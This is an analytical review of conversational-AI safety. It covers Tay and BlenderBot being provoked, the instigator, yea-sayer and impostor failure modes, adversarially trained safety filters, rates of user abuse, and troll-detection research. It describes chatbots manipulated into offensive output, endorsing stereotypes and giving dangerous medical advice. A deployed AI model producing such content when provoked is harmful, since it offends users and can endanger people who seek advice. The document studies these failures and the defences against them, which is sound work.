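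The papers that cite the commentary repeat little of this. In 2019 Dinan and colleagues cited it for the fact that users attacked Tay and Microsoft shut it down. Xu and colleagues reported its argument that developers must plan for attacks on any public system that learns from its interactions, but their next sentence extended the lesson to every model that faces users, whether or not it learns. They kept the need to withstand attack and left out the review boards and the controlled learning environment.

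That extension points to the commentary's most serious weakness, which is that its thesis covers only software that changes through use. Most of the damage in the documented cases didn't depend on such changes. Xu and colleagues tested a version of BlenderBot whose training had ended. They gave it 180 conversations in which workers had tried to provoke a bot, and judges rated only 55% of its replies safe. A company that stopped its chatbot from learning would have met the main concern of Miller and colleagues, but the chatbot would still have been easy to provoke.

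Their reasons also apply to chatbots that their definition leaves out. A neural network is just as hard to interpret after its training ends, and its developers can't list everything it might say. In an earlier paper, the three had written that they would prefer artificial agents to be "boringly predictable", and a chatbot trained on a billion Reddit comments is not. The burden of care therefore probably ought to apply to all such chatbots, although review boards would then have far more to review.

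The demand for extra safeguards also has no obvious stopping point. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that Microsoft had already filtered and tested Tay, but after any failure a critic can say there should have been more testing. Xu and colleagues faced the same difficulty. Their safest system still gave unsafe replies to 3.4% of provocations, and they asked whether such a rate would be acceptable in a public chatbot, but neither paper gives a threshold.

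### Provoked offence as one harm of three

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie et al., 2021) sorts failures by what the chatbot does and leaves open whether the user meant harm.

The instigator effect occurs when the chatbot itself produces harmful content, as Tay did. Whether content is harmful can depend on who is listening. For example, a chatbot called Alana read out a news article and announced that Santa Claus was dead, which would be harmless to most adults but not to a young child.

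The yea-sayer effect occurs when a chatbot agrees with a harmful remark or otherwise responds badly to it. The example comes from a 2019 study that tested Microsoft's Zo with negative stereotypes. When told that women exaggerate their problems at work, Zo replied with a mild curse at women.

The impostor effect occurs when a chatbot gives unsafe advice in a situation where someone could get hurt. In a 2018 study of voice assistants, a participant told Apple's Siri about taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, for back pain, and asked how many drinks were safe on a night out. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. The participant took this to mean that drinking was fine until ten, which the researchers judged could have led to death.

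Nobody in that conversation was hostile or said anything offensive. A filter that checks messages one at a time would have passed both the polite question and the reply about an alarm. Zo's reply is a milder case of the same problem, since much of what was wrong with it was the remark it endorsed. A filter on users' messages can help when the user's remark is openly hateful, but not when the user is only asking for advice. The argument against focusing on trolls is therefore that it leads developers to look for offensive wording and hostile intent, when some of the most serious harms involve neither.

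Some evidence for this comes from Xu and colleagues, who were building filters. They had pairs of workers talk about politics, religion, drugs, sex or medical advice, and collected 1,811 examples. Their safety classifier flagged 9.61% of them. That low rate is reasonable, since people can discuss their medication without offending anyone, but it means a filter against offence does very little to stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice.

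In *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested detection tools on replies that are unsafe only in context. They gathered about 11,000 pairs of a message and a reply, mostly from Reddit and partly written by chatbots. Annotators checked that each reply seemed safe by itself, and the researchers then labelled it again alongside the message it answered. The unsafe replies included agreement with toxic remarks, unqualified medical advice and indifference to signs that a user might be suicidal. Existing tools, including Perspective, "fail severely" on these pairs.

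The failure was partly due to how Sun and colleagues built their dataset. They had removed every reply that looked unsafe out of context, so a tool that checks single messages had nothing to detect. The dataset also can't be used to estimate how often replies that are unsafe only in context occur in real conversations. Their tests of well-known chatbots of the time, including BlenderBot, are more informative. All of the chatbots had more trouble with these replies than with openly unsafe ones.

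The three effects soon became a common way to describe the field. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) uses them to explain what tests of a chatbot's social impact should cover. *Towards Explainable and Safe Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (2023) applies them to chatbots for people in distress, who tend to be frank with a machine. Their frankness makes the yea-sayer effect more dangerous, since the chatbot may agree with a remark that implies self-harm.

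Another criticism is that the labels filters learn from, such as "offensive" and "safe", record people's judgements, which differ between cultures and change over time. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues cite a warning by Thylstrup and Waseem that sorting language into two classes risks reproducing existing inequalities, and other studies have found classifiers that associate some dialects with toxicity. Xu and colleagues admit that their annotators were all English speakers in the United States. Because they counted a message as offensive when several annotators agreed, they could also have missed things that offend only a minority.

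Training on attacks does not correct this and could reinforce it. In Dinan and colleagues' 2019 experiment, the worker who wrote a message also decided that it was offensive. Each round of attacks made the filter better at recognising what those workers considered offensive, which may differ from what other people do.

Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues recommend a process rather than a particular filter. They say researchers should decide whom a model is for, imagine how it could do harm, test for those harms, consult outsiders, and give users a way to report problems. This process resembles the burden of care and applies whether or not a model learns after release, but it is much less strict. Miller and colleagues want boards to examine a system before its public release, while the 2021 framework leaves the decision about release to the researchers and is meant not to block useful research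 except in extreme cases.

The best answer to these objections is that they count only against filters that read one message at a time. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier that reads the preceding message as well as the reply, and describe it as highly accurate on their data. Dinan and colleagues, who advocate attack training, pointed out in 2019 that cheerful encouragement becomes dangerous when the other person has just asked about hurting themselves. When they gave their best classifier the earlier conversation, its F1 on attacks that depended on context rose from 59.0% to 66.4%. Xu and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recognise sensitive topics, including medical advice, so that the chatbot could decline to answer. The classifier caught about 71% of the medical examples.

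These remedies help with the yea-sayer effect more than with the impostor effect. A chatbot that changes the subject after a hateful remark does no further harm. If it changes the subject when a user asks about mixing painkillers and alcohol, it avoids giving bad advice, but the user still doesn't know the answer and may go out drinking. Someone or something other than the filter has to supply the right answer.

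It is also difficult to measure whether a chatbot has agreed with someone. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues gave five chatbots 510 statements that insulted social groups and used three automatic methods to judge the replies. For DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit, 76% of replies were positive in tone, which suggested agreement, but 96% contained a negation, which suggested that it nearly always disagreed. A classifier that read the whole exchange flagged 72% as offensive. The negation result was misleading because over half of the replies began "I don't know why you're being downvoted" and then went on to agree. In *SafetyKit*, the later version of this work, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2022) concluded that such tools can roughly compare systems but still have several shortcomings.

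### Safety inside the model

If filters can only withhold replies, it makes sense to want a chatbot that produces good ones. Xu and colleagues hold that in the long term a chatbot should itself understand when it is saying something unsafe. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the three effects. They argue that better training data may fix the instigator effect, but that the other two require a model that recognises a dangerous situation and acts on it, for example by consulting a human expert. They also criticise the usual tests of chatbots, which reward humanlike or engaging replies without measuring whether anyone gets hurt.

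Experiments by Xu and colleagues in 2020 favoured the separate filter. They used the same safety classifier in two ways. As a filter around BlenderBot, it raised the share of safe replies to provocation from 55% to 87.2%. When they used it only during training, the share rose to 75.6%, so building safety into the model achieved about two-thirds of the filter's improvement. They treated closing the gap as a task for future research.

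That result is now mostly of historical interest. Chatbots in 2020 understood far less than current ones, and a method that depends on the model's understanding should gain the most as models improve. The test also used provocation and judged replies by whether they were offensive, so it couldn't show which approach better handles a sincere medical question. Developers can use both approaches by putting a filter around a chatbot trained to be safe.

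### The facts in dispute

A developer could follow all of this advice by training a filter on attacks, submitting the chatbot to a review board and testing it for bad medical advice. But time and money are limited, and the best way to spend them depends on several factual questions.

- How many users are hostile? Attack-trained filters matter most if provocation is common. If it is rare, bad advice to sincere users probably does more harm, except where a single provocation can reach a large audience or change the model for everyone.
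- Can a program identify trolls? Miller and colleagues suggest that Tay might have avoided learning abuse if it had been able to judge the credibility of the people talking to it. Developers who could do this reliably would have less need to judge every message by its wording.
- Does a filter trained on paid workers' attacks stop people whose methods it has never seen? If it doesn't, the case for delaying or restricting a chatbot's release becomes stronger.
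- Can developers remove trolls' contributions before a chatbot learns from them? Miller and colleagues assume that learning from the public is dangerous without strict control. A dependable way to clean the data would weaken that assumption and let developers keep the benefits of user feedback.
- What does filtering cost ordinary users? Even a filter that stops most attacks may be a poor bargain if it regularly silences harmless conversation, especially when the people it silences are mostly those whose speech the annotators didn't understand.

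## How many users are hostile, and who they are

Estimates of how many people abuse chatbots run from 6% of users to more than half. Much of that spread exists because some researchers counted people, while others counted conversations, messages or words. A user who swears at a bot once a year counts as one abusive person but adds almost nothing to a count of abusive messages. The case for attack-trained filters depends on provocation, which none of the figures directly measures.

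### Early counts

*Stupid computer!*, a 2005 paper by De Angeli and Carpenter about the chatbot Jabberwacky, gives a figure of about one in ten. Rollo Carpenter had created the bot for entertainment and companionship, and it had been online since 1997. It picked its replies by comparing the current conversation with past ones, and added what users typed to its database.

The two researchers selected 146 conversations from the logs for Monday 22 November 2004. They took all 103 in which the user had typed more than 20 messages and a random selection of shorter ones. They then dropped ten that were mostly in other languages, leaving 136. Fourteen of those were mainly about hard-core sex, and harsh verbal abuse was normal in them. The sample may understate how common such conversations were that day. They averaged ten turns, so most must have been among the shorter conversations, which the researchers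 only sampled.

De Angeli and Carpenter's paper also contains a different 10% figure. It lists 147 nouns, verbs and adjectives that users typed often, and about a tenth of them, or roughly 15 words, were insulting or offensive. Tysome reported this in Times Higher Education as 10% of all the words used, which is far too high. The most common swear word appeared 70 times in the sample, while "you" appeared 1,751 times.

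Many of the insults were reactions to the bot. Users called Jabberwacky a liar 22 times, usually because it had contradicted itself, and called it stupid when they wanted to stress that it was a machine. De Angeli and Carpenter suggest that users see themselves as masters and the bot as a slave, so that abuse is a social norm in this setting rather than antisocial behaviour. They support this with a handful of excerpts and call their analysis preliminary. If they are right, rudeness to a chatbot is weak evidence of how someone treats people.

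De Angeli had asked a group of people to chat with a bot for a week and hand in their logs. She found less abuse, and milder abuse, than on Jabberwacky's site, probably because people restrain themselves when they know a researcher will read their messages. Studies with recruited users are therefore likely to give rates that are too low, which would explain why earlier researchers had missed the problem.

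In 2015, Hill and colleagues reported almost 30 times more profanity towards Cleverbot, another of Carpenter's chatbots, than towards people. This ratio doesn't give the share of users who swear. If people seldom swear at each other, a few users who swear often could produce it.

One explanation for the difference is that people change their behaviour when they think they are talking to a machine. Lortie and Guitton examined this in *Judgment of the humanness of an interlocutor* (2011), using conversations from the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges exchange typed messages with people and programs and try to tell them apart. They focused on the human contestants, some of whom the judges mistook for machines. The judges wrote differently to these people than to those they recognised as human. However, the interest a judge showed also predicted the verdict, so the judges may have been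 more likely to decide they were talking to a machine because they were already bored.

Developers confirm that abuse happens but don't give a rate. Steve Worswick, who created the chatbot Mitsuku, says in *when users get mean these chatbots sass back* (2020) that it was often the target of obscene talk. He doesn't believe that a program can suffer abuse, but he took measures against it, partly because he didn't want to provide "a punching bag for abusive users". He also complained that a log of 20 messages repeating the same swear word was of no use for improving the bot. A user who sends such messages is abusive but probably isn't trying very hard to get an offensive answer.

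### Rude messages to BlenderBot 3

The best-known figure from a neural chatbot is for Meta's BlenderBot 3. Ju and colleagues report that paid raters judged 31% of users' messages to be of poor quality. A message could be poor because it was off topic, ignored the bot, made no sense, was incorrect, or was rude or inappropriate. The raters put 42% of the poor messages in the rude or inappropriate category. The share of all messages that were rude or inappropriate is therefore:

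0.31 × 0.42 ≈ 0.13, or 13%

The other 18% of messages were poor for reasons that needn't involve any hostility.

Ju and colleagues conclude that there may be "a significant amount of trolls" among real users. The 13% figure gives only weak support for this because it counts messages, not people. It could mean that about one user in eight was always rude, or that every user was rude in about one message out of eight.

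A rude message also isn't necessarily adversarial. Someone who calls a chatbot useless after its third wrong answer is rude, but wants a better answer, not an offensive one. Sexual remarks are inappropriate, but the people who make them may want the bot to play along, or may just be curious about what it will do. But a troll can provoke a bot without being rude, as Xu and colleagues' paid attackers did when they were steered away from profanity. The 13% therefore includes many people who were not provoking the bot and leaves out some who were.

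To find "troll-like" messages, Ju and colleagues asked three workers whether each of 527 messages was a good response to what the bot had said. Workers can judge that from the text, but they can only guess at the user's purpose. A message from a user who was merely confused would also fail this test.

Users flagged only 0.11% of BlenderBot 3's messages as inappropriate, which gives some reason to think that successful provocation was much rarer than rudeness. If most of the rude messages were provocations, either nearly all of them failed or the people who sent them didn't report the result. Underreporting is plausible, since a troll who gets an offensive reply has no reason to complain about it.

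### Current chatbots

In November 2026 the analytics company Searchable published figures on how Americans talk to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Its main finding, quoted in NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026), was that 33% of American users had sworn at or insulted one of these chatbots in the past year. Searchable analysed 8 million messages from September 2025 to September 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026). The radio station calls this a survey, but Searchable didn't ask people what they had done.

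The third of users who were abusive includes anyone who insulted a chatbot even once in twelve months. Over the same period and across the same three chatbots, Searchable also found 19.1 derogatory words in every 10,000 that users typed or spoke, or about one in 520. Many people therefore seem to be abusive occasionally, while abuse seems to be a tiny part of what chatbots receive. The word count may also include words that weren't aimed at the bot, for instance when a user pastes in an angry email and asks for help with a reply.

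Searchable found that 52% of hostile messages followed a failure by the chatbot, such as ignoring an instruction, giving a false answer or misunderstanding the request (葉, 2026, *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*). Another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture. So at least half of the hostile messages came from people annoyed that the chatbot hadn't done what they asked. Some of the 8% may have come from trolls whose provocation the chatbot had just refused. The remaining 40% could include more provocation, but could equally have come from bad-tempered people.

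24 Канал reports that chatbots eventually fixed 31% of problems when users swore in their complaints, against 41% when users corrected them calmly. Problems stayed unsolved in 35% and 24% of cases respectively. (葉 gives 24% and 35% as the success rates, apparently confusing them with the unsolved cases.) People may swear more at harder problems, so this doesn't prove that swearing makes answers worse. It does show again that much of this abuse occurs while people are trying to get something done.

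Self-reported hostility towards chatbots varies widely between surveys. heise online's *Men insult AI bots* describes a survey by Bitkom, the German IT industry association, in which 6% of 1,005 respondents said they had insulted an AI chatbot (9% of men and 3% of women). TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* states in its headline that most people have sworn at a chatbot at least once, based on a survey by Tidio, a company that sells customer-service software. The surveys asked different questions, and a person can swear at a chatbot without considering it an insult. People may also forget that they did either, or prefer not to admit it.

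| Chatbots and period | What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jabberwacky, one day in 2004 | Conversations mainly about hard-core sex | About 10% |
| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | Users' messages that were rude or inappropriate | About 13% |
| ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, 2025–26 | US users who swore at or insulted a chatbot within a year | 33% |
| ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, 2025–26 | Derogatory words among all words from US users | 0.19% |
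| AI chatbots in general, Bitkom survey | Respondents who said they had insulted one | 6% |

These rates can't show whether users have become more or less hostile since 2004, because no two measure the same thing. People also use the chatbots for different reasons. They visited Jabberwacky to amuse themselves, and many wanted to see what it would say. Most people who open a current assistant have a task for it, which gives them less reason to provoke it and more reason to lose patience.

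### Whether trolls are a distinct kind of person

Journalists often portray trolls as a small group of unusually nasty people, and some research supports this view. Buckels and colleagues linked trolling to sadism in 2014, and other researchers have linked aggression to low baseline arousal, a biological trait. Researchers who study trolls' motives cite boredom, fun and the wish to vent anger. Dinan and colleagues drew their picture of trolls from two works in this literature, Shachaf and Hara (2010) and Bishop (2014).

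This research has gaps that matter for chatbots. Several of the studies examined a few notorious people already identified as trolls, as Herring and colleagues did with Kent. A link between sadism and trolling also doesn't show what share of trolling comes from sadists. Sadists could be far more likely than other people to troll and still write only a minority of troll posts, because they are greatly outnumbered.

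*Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) tested whether circumstances could make ordinary people troll. The researchers recruited 667 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and didn't tell them the purpose beforehand. Each person first took an easy or hard version of a five-minute, 15-question quiz, then learned how their score compared with a supposed average of eight. People averaged 11.2 correct answers on the easy quiz and 1.9 on the hard one. The hard quiz put people in a much worse mood. On a questionnaire where a higher score means a worse mood, the easy-quiz group averaged 12.2 and the hard-quiz group 40.8.

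The participants then joined an online discussion and had to post at least one comment. The article under discussion argued that women should vote for Hillary Clinton over Bernie Sanders in the 2016 Democratic primaries. For some participants the first three comments were troll posts, and for others they were mild. The researchers ran eight separate copies of the discussion for each combination of quiz and comments, so that one person's outburst couldn't distort a whole condition. Two experts who didn't know which condition a post came from then labelled all 791 posts. The share they labelled as trolling was:

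| | Mild first comments | Troll posts as first comments |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 35% | 47% |
| Hard quiz | 49% | 68% |

In the researchers' statistical model, the hard quiz raised the odds of trolling by 89% and the troll posts raised them by 68%. (The odds are the number of troll posts per ordinary post, so a 35% share means odds of about 0.54.) Both effects were statistically significant, but the model didn't show that either one strengthened the other. Cheng and colleagues argue that a few habitual trolls couldn't have produced such differences, and that a substantial part of the population must be susceptible.

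That argument is sound, but it depends on a very broad definition of trolling. The experts labelled a post as trolling if it was offensive, irrelevant or designed to get an angry response, "whether intentional or not". Their examples range from vicious personal attacks to an off-topic prediction that Ted Cruz would become president. Even in the friendliest condition, they labelled more than a third of the posts as trolling, which is hard to believe if trolling means joining a conversation in order to wreck it. Participants also had to comment on a divisive subject whether or not they had anything to say. So the experiment shows that frustration and bad examples make ordinary people behave worse, but not that they make people troll in this narrower sense.

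Cheng and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real discussions on CNN's website between December 2012 and August 2013. The data covered 865,248 users and about 16.5 million posts. Other users had flagged 3.5% of the posts for abuse, and the researchers treated these flags as a sign of trolling. Users with no earlier flagged posts wrote 26% of the flagged ones, which the researchers take as evidence that ordinary people are responsible for much of the trolling.

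The same figure can support the opposite view, since people with a record wrote the other 74%. The 26% must also include the first offences of people who went on to offend regularly, since everyone starts with a clean record. Individual flagging rates are better evidence of occasional lapses. Among people with a flagged post who had written at least ten posts, 40% had a smaller share of their posts flagged than the site's average.

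The researchers also compared pairs of users who had been equally active and had clean records until one of them was flagged. That user's next post in a different discussion was flagged 4.6% of the time, against 2.1% for the other user. The risk was highest when the next post came within five minutes and then declined, which fits a temporary bad mood. Taking part in an exchange where someone else was flagged had a smaller effect, 2.2% against 1.7%. The time of day mattered even less, as the same users had 4.1% of their posts flagged in the morning and 4.3% late at night.

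Cheng and colleagues also built a model to predict whether a post would be flagged. Given one flagged and one unflagged post, it would rate the flagged one as riskier about 78% of the time. Recent flags and the state of the discussion predicted trolling better than the user's longer history did. But the researchers excluded banned users and anyone whose posts had all been deleted from this part of the study, because they were interested in the general population. They note that many banned users are clearly identifiable trolls. Without those users, the comparison can't settle how much circumstances and character each contribute to trolling overall.

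The two bodies of research are easier to reconcile than the title *Anyone Can Become a Troll* suggests. A small group may troll habitually because they enjoy it, while a much larger group behaves badly when frustrated. Searchable's figures fit the second group well. A chatbot that keeps misunderstanding a request frustrates its user much as the hard quiz did, and 52% of the hostile messages followed that sort of failure. Other people's troll posts should have less influence in a private chat, but they could still affect a bot that replies in public, as Tay did, or users who first read about a bot's weaknesses on a forum.

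### Repeat offenders and occasional lapses

How a developer should respond depends on how the abuse is spread among users. Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 messages, and 13% of all the messages are rude. If 130 people send nothing but rude messages, the developer can ban them and stop all the rudeness without losing any civil messages. But if all 1,000 people send 13 rude messages each, a ban strict enough to stop the rudeness would leave the service with no users.

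In CNN's data, permanently banning people after their first flagged post could have prevented up to 74% of the flagged posts, but it would also have removed many people over a single lapse. When Cheng and colleagues tracked users with clean records after a flagged post, more than 95% of the users' next posts drew no flag. A ban after several offences would spare most of these people, but would let habitual trolls do more damage first. Cheng and colleagues suggest that their results support limiting how quickly people can post again, a milder measure that some forums already use.

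Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has prohibited "sustained and needless" abuse or cruelty towards its Claude models. An angry outburst after a wrong answer would presumably not count as sustained. The rule has little to do with users who try to provoke offensive replies, since they can do so politely, without abusing the model.

A third of users have such lapses in a year, so developers can't exclude people for them. They can instead make the chatbot fail less often, have it reply in a way that calms people down, or filter individual messages. Unlike user-level detection, which assumes that trolls tend to be repeat offenders, these measures don't require developers to decide who is a troll.

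Counting hostile users matters less for a bot that posts in public. Once people knew about Tay's copying command, a few hundred of them would have been enough to fill its feed. Trolls could therefore do most of the damage even if they were far too rare to show up in any of these statistics.

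## How trolls are detected on public forums

Researchers build most troll detectors by training a model to distinguish users or messages already identified as trolling from a comparison group, using measurable features such as posts per day or the number of swear words. The model then scores new users or messages. Because nobody can observe a troll's intention, the training labels rely on substitutes, such as a moderator's ban, another user's accusation or a leaked contract. The model therefore learns to predict these substitutes, which may differ from trolling.

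### Finding the owner of a fake profile

*Supervised machine learning for the detection of troll profiles in twitter* (2016) is the study that Dinan and colleagues cite for trolls. In it, Galán-García, Gaviria de la Puerta and colleagues addressed the narrower problem of identifying who was behind fake Twitter profiles that defamed people. Their method assumes that the owner of a fake profile also has a real one on the same network, and it links the two by how similar their posts are. The researchers applied it in an elementary school, where it helped to identify and stop a case of cyberbullying.

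The method identifies the person behind a fake profile, but somebody must first decide that the profile is abusive. A school also has a short list of suspects, whereas a forum or public chatbot may have millions of users. The method might help a forum recognise a banned troll who returns under a new name. But knowing who a user is doesn't show whether their next message is a provocation, so the study gives little guidance on building a safety filter.

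### Predicting whom moderators will ban

In their 2015 study, Cheng and colleagues used permanent bans to identify badly behaved users. Disqus, which ran the comment sections, gave them a complete record of CNN.com, the political site Breitbart.com and the gaming site IGN.com from March 2012 to August 2013. It covered nearly 40 million posts by 1.7 million users. Moderators banned 3.3% of users on CNN, 2.2% on Breitbart and 1.7% on IGN. A ban is a clearer sign of bad behaviour than a downvote, which may only express disagreement, but moderators ban users for insults and discrimination as well as trolling.

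On CNN, a typical banned user had written 264 posts and an average user 22, so a simple comparison would mostly have measured how much people posted. Cheng and colleagues therefore paired each banned user with someone who had posted about as much and as often but had never been banned. After exclusions, they had 10,476 banned users from CNN, 736 from Breitbart and 660 from IGN.

Compared with other users, banned users wrote posts that had less in common with the posts just before them in the thread. Their posts were also harder to read and contained more swearing, fewer positive words and fewer softening words such as "perhaps". These differences were small. Banned users also wrote more posts in each thread and drew more replies, which fits the traditional view of trolls as luring others into pointless arguments. On CNN they were more likely to start discussions, while on the other two sites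 they were more likely to join existing ones.

The behaviour of users who were later banned also got worse over time. Paid workers rated the appropriateness of posts from the beginning and end of users' time on the site, on a scale from 1 to 5. On CNN, the banned users' average fell from 3.0 to 2.3, and the other users' from 3.5 to 3.2. Moderators also became less patient with the banned users. When Cheng and colleagues paired early and late posts of similar quality, moderators were more likely to have deleted the late one, but only if a banned user had written it. A ban therefore partly reflects the user's reputation.

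Harsh moderation may have made users' later posts worse. Cheng and colleagues compared users who had at least four of their first five posts deleted with users who had at most one deleted, though a text classifier had rated their posts equally good. The first group wrote worse posts afterwards. The researchers blame excessive censorship, but the classifier only partly reproduced human ratings. Moderators may have seen faults that it missed, and the users may have kept making them.

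To predict bans, the researchers gave a model each user's first ten posts and four kinds of information. They measured the results by AUC, which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen banned user as riskier than a randomly chosen user from the comparison group. Guessing gives 0.5. The averages for the three sites were:

| Information given to the model | Examples | AUC |
|---|---|---|
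| Text of the posts | Length, readability, emotional words | 0.62 |
| Text and activity | Posts per day, posts per thread | 0.71 |
| Text, activity and other users' reactions | Votes, reports, replies | 0.79 |
| All of these and moderators' actions | Share of posts deleted | 0.82 |

With only the first five posts, the full model still reached an AUC of 0.80. Early warning could be useful, because CNN's banned users lasted 42 days on average and moderators deleted 124 of their posts before banning them. The model also worked fairly well on a site it hadn't been trained on, with an average AUC of 0.74. A simpler model based on the words and word pairs banned users favoured did much worse on unfamiliar sites, at 0.58, which suggests that trolls' vocabulary varies more from site to site than their behaviour does.

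The model caught 99% of the banned users who had more than half their posts deleted by moderators, but only 41% of the rest. Cheng and colleagues raised the second figure to 57% by giving those users more weight in training. They acknowledge that someone who starts arguments while appearing normal may behave quite differently from the people they studied.

In a test where half the users had been banned, about one in five of the users the model flagged had never received a ban. The share of wrong flags would be much higher on a real site. The published scores imply that the model caught about 64% of the banned users and wrongly flagged about 16% of the others. Among 1,000 ordinary CNN users, 33 of whom would eventually be banned, it would flag 21 of those 33 and about 155 other people, so only one flag in eight would be right. The real result might be somewhat better, since the model was better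 at telling banned users from the general public than from equally active users.

### Accusations, contracts and reports as labels

Moderators can't easily ban trolls who stay within the rules. Mihaylov and Nakov (2019), in *Hunting for Troll Comments in News Community Forums*, studied such trolls on the website of Dnevnik, a Bulgarian newspaper. Some were paid to manipulate opinion. A leaked contract published by the news outlet Bivol described a service of 250 pro-government comments a month, posted under various fake profiles and from changing IP addresses.

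The leaks identified 650 paid comments on Dnevnik's forum. The researchers also found 578 comments that had drawn a reply accusing the author of trolling. For each of these comments, they picked another from the same thread by a frequent user whom nobody had ever accused. They trained a classifier on the comments' words, sentiment, grammar, punctuation, posting time and position in the thread. It distinguished either kind of troll comment from ordinary ones with 81–82% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

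For the comments that had drawn accusations, time and position alone gave 81% accuracy, compared with 78% for all the features together and 64% for swear words alone. The accused trolls apparently wrote much like everyone else but behaved differently. The labels may explain part of this result, because a comment can draw an accusation only if someone replies to it, and its position in the thread affects how many people reply. Wording helped more in detecting paid trolls. Mihaylov and Nakov suggest that these trolls had to defend set talking points, which limited their vocabulary.

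Mihaylov and Nakov worried that relying on accusations might amount to a "witch hunt", so they tested whether a model could identify accused users from all their comments. Its accuracy was 81% for users with at least five alleged troll comments and 86% for those with at least 20. They take this as a sign that the most frequently accused users may really be trolls, but it could equally mean that a model can learn which people a forum dislikes. A better test would be to train the model on paid trolls and try it on accused ones, but confirmed cases are scarce. *Exposing Paid Opinion Manipulation Trolls* (2021), which uses the same forum, counts 314 active users whom at least five others had called trolls, but only 15 known paid trolls.

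In *TrollSpot*, Li, Gharibshah and colleagues (2018) relied on readers' reports of inappropriate comments. They gathered 7 million comments by about 200,000 Disqus users, mostly on news sites, and described each user by 73 features. These covered how long users stayed in a discussion, which other users they regularly appeared with, when they posted and how they wrote. The researchers counted a user as misbehaving if the user had at least 32 comments that several readers had reported. Their model distinguished 200 misbehaving users from 200 equally active users with no such comments, with an AUC of 0.90. That is higher than Cheng and colleagues' figure, but the task was easier because the test left out everyone between the two extremes.

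Li and colleagues also tried to separate trolls from other kinds of offender. Three people read the comments of the 200 misbehaving users and classed 104 as trolls, 75 as political or religious fanatics and 21 as spammers. The model's precision for trolls was 86% and its recall was 73%, and the figures for fanatics were almost the same. This is one of the few attempts to distinguish provocation from sincere extremism, though the evaluators could only infer users' purposes from their comments. Across the whole dataset, the model flagged 0.86% of users as misbehaving with high confidence and classed about half of those as trolls.

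### Sentiment, threads and enemies

*A Survey on Troll Detection* (Tomaiuolo, Lombardo and colleagues, 2020) sorts detectors by whether they examine single posts, whole threads, a user's behaviour or relationships within a community. The simplest detectors count negative words or estimate how angry a post sounds, and they have proved disappointing. In one study of political tweets, few of the users with the worst sentiment scores were trolls, and many just held unpopular but defensible opinions.

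Ouled Dlala and colleagues detect trolls by examining a whole thread. Their method measures how far each user's messages conflict with everyone else's, then divides the users into two groups and labels the more conflicting group trolls. In a simulated thread of four users, the troll scored 0.20 and the others between 0.05 and 0.06. They also tested the method on a simulated thread of eight users, but not on any real threads. Because the method always makes two groups, it would find a troll even in a perfectly friendly conversation.

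Some sites record relationships between users, which can help detect trolls. On the technology forum Slashdot, users can mark one another as friends or foes, and researchers have used these links to find unpopular members. Other detectors combine all the available evidence. In *A holistic system for troll detection on Twitter*, Fornacciari, Mordonini and colleagues (2018) used several groups of features to reach 95.5% accuracy and concluded that no single kind was enough. These methods depend on the data each site provides, and Tomaiuolo and colleagues warn that developers must adapt them for each new platform.

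### Detectors built on large language models

Recent work uses large language models instead of hand-picked features, mostly to find state-sponsored trolls. In *Cross-National Information Attacks*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied comments on Naver, South Korea's main news portal. They started with 70 accounts that a Korean security institute had exposed as foreign trolls, then added the trolls' followers, the accounts the trolls followed and everyone who had commented on the same articles. This gave them 112 million comments by 4 million users.

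The researchers' detector classifies each comment by whether it appears to come from a particular neighbouring country, whether it expresses moral praise or condemnation, and which country it targets. A comment counts as suspected trolling if it seems to come from that neighbour and either condemns South Korea or the neighbour's rivals, or praises the neighbour or its partners. The researchers labelled 1,452 comments by hand and used up to 400 of them to train OpenAI's GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 then labelled about 50,000 more comments, which the researchers used to train much smaller models that could process the whole collection with less computation.

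On 1,000 hand-labelled test comments, GPT-4.1 reached an F1 of about 95% for the final troll label, and the small models reached 92–93%. On the individual questions, the models were almost perfect at judging where a comment came from, largely because Naver displays the writer's region, but much worse at identifying the target of praise or condemnation (F1 between about 47% and 71%). The location marker therefore contributes a good deal to the high overall score. A sincere critic of South Korea who lives in the neighbouring country and writes imperfect Korean could also meet every condition for the troll label.

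Kim and colleagues then combined the comment labels for each user and identified 23,998 suspected accounts, about 0.6% of the total. They call the accounts suspected because nobody has verified them. In *X-Troll*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that general-purpose language models struggle with subtle propaganda, and that adding experts' knowledge of manipulative language improves the results. Both systems also show the evidence for a decision, which helps moderators check it. But a state-sponsored troll who repeats political messages for years has little in common with someone who spends an evening trying to make a chatbot swear.

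### Judging messages or judging people

These scores come from different labels and test sets, so they don't show which method is best.

| Study | Source of the label | What the model judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Moderators' bans | Users, from their first ten posts | AUC 0.82 |
| Mihaylov and Nakov | Accusations or leaked contracts | Single comments | 81–82% accuracy |
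| Li and colleagues | Readers' reports | Users | AUC 0.90 |
| Kim and colleagues | Hand labelling | Single comments, later combined by user | F1 92–95% for comments |

Message-level detection works from a person's first message, and someone wrongly flagged loses only that message. User-level detection needs a posting history. *The dark side of news community forums*, another study of paid trolls, reports that it works best for people with 100 comments or more. Someone wrongly identified as a troll can lose access to the site, while a real troll may simply open a new account. Deliberate rewording got past early toxicity detectors, but user-level detection may still identify a troll who rewords every message by when, where and how often he posts.

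Xu and colleagues note that many effective abuse detectors in working products use information about the user, although their own filters don't. Their 2020 experiment on cleaning training data is a rare direct comparison of filtering by exchange and filtering by author. In the Reddit conversations used to train the chatbots, deleting individual flagged exchanges left 70% of the data, while deleting all posts by authors with more than 12% of their posts flagged left 30%.

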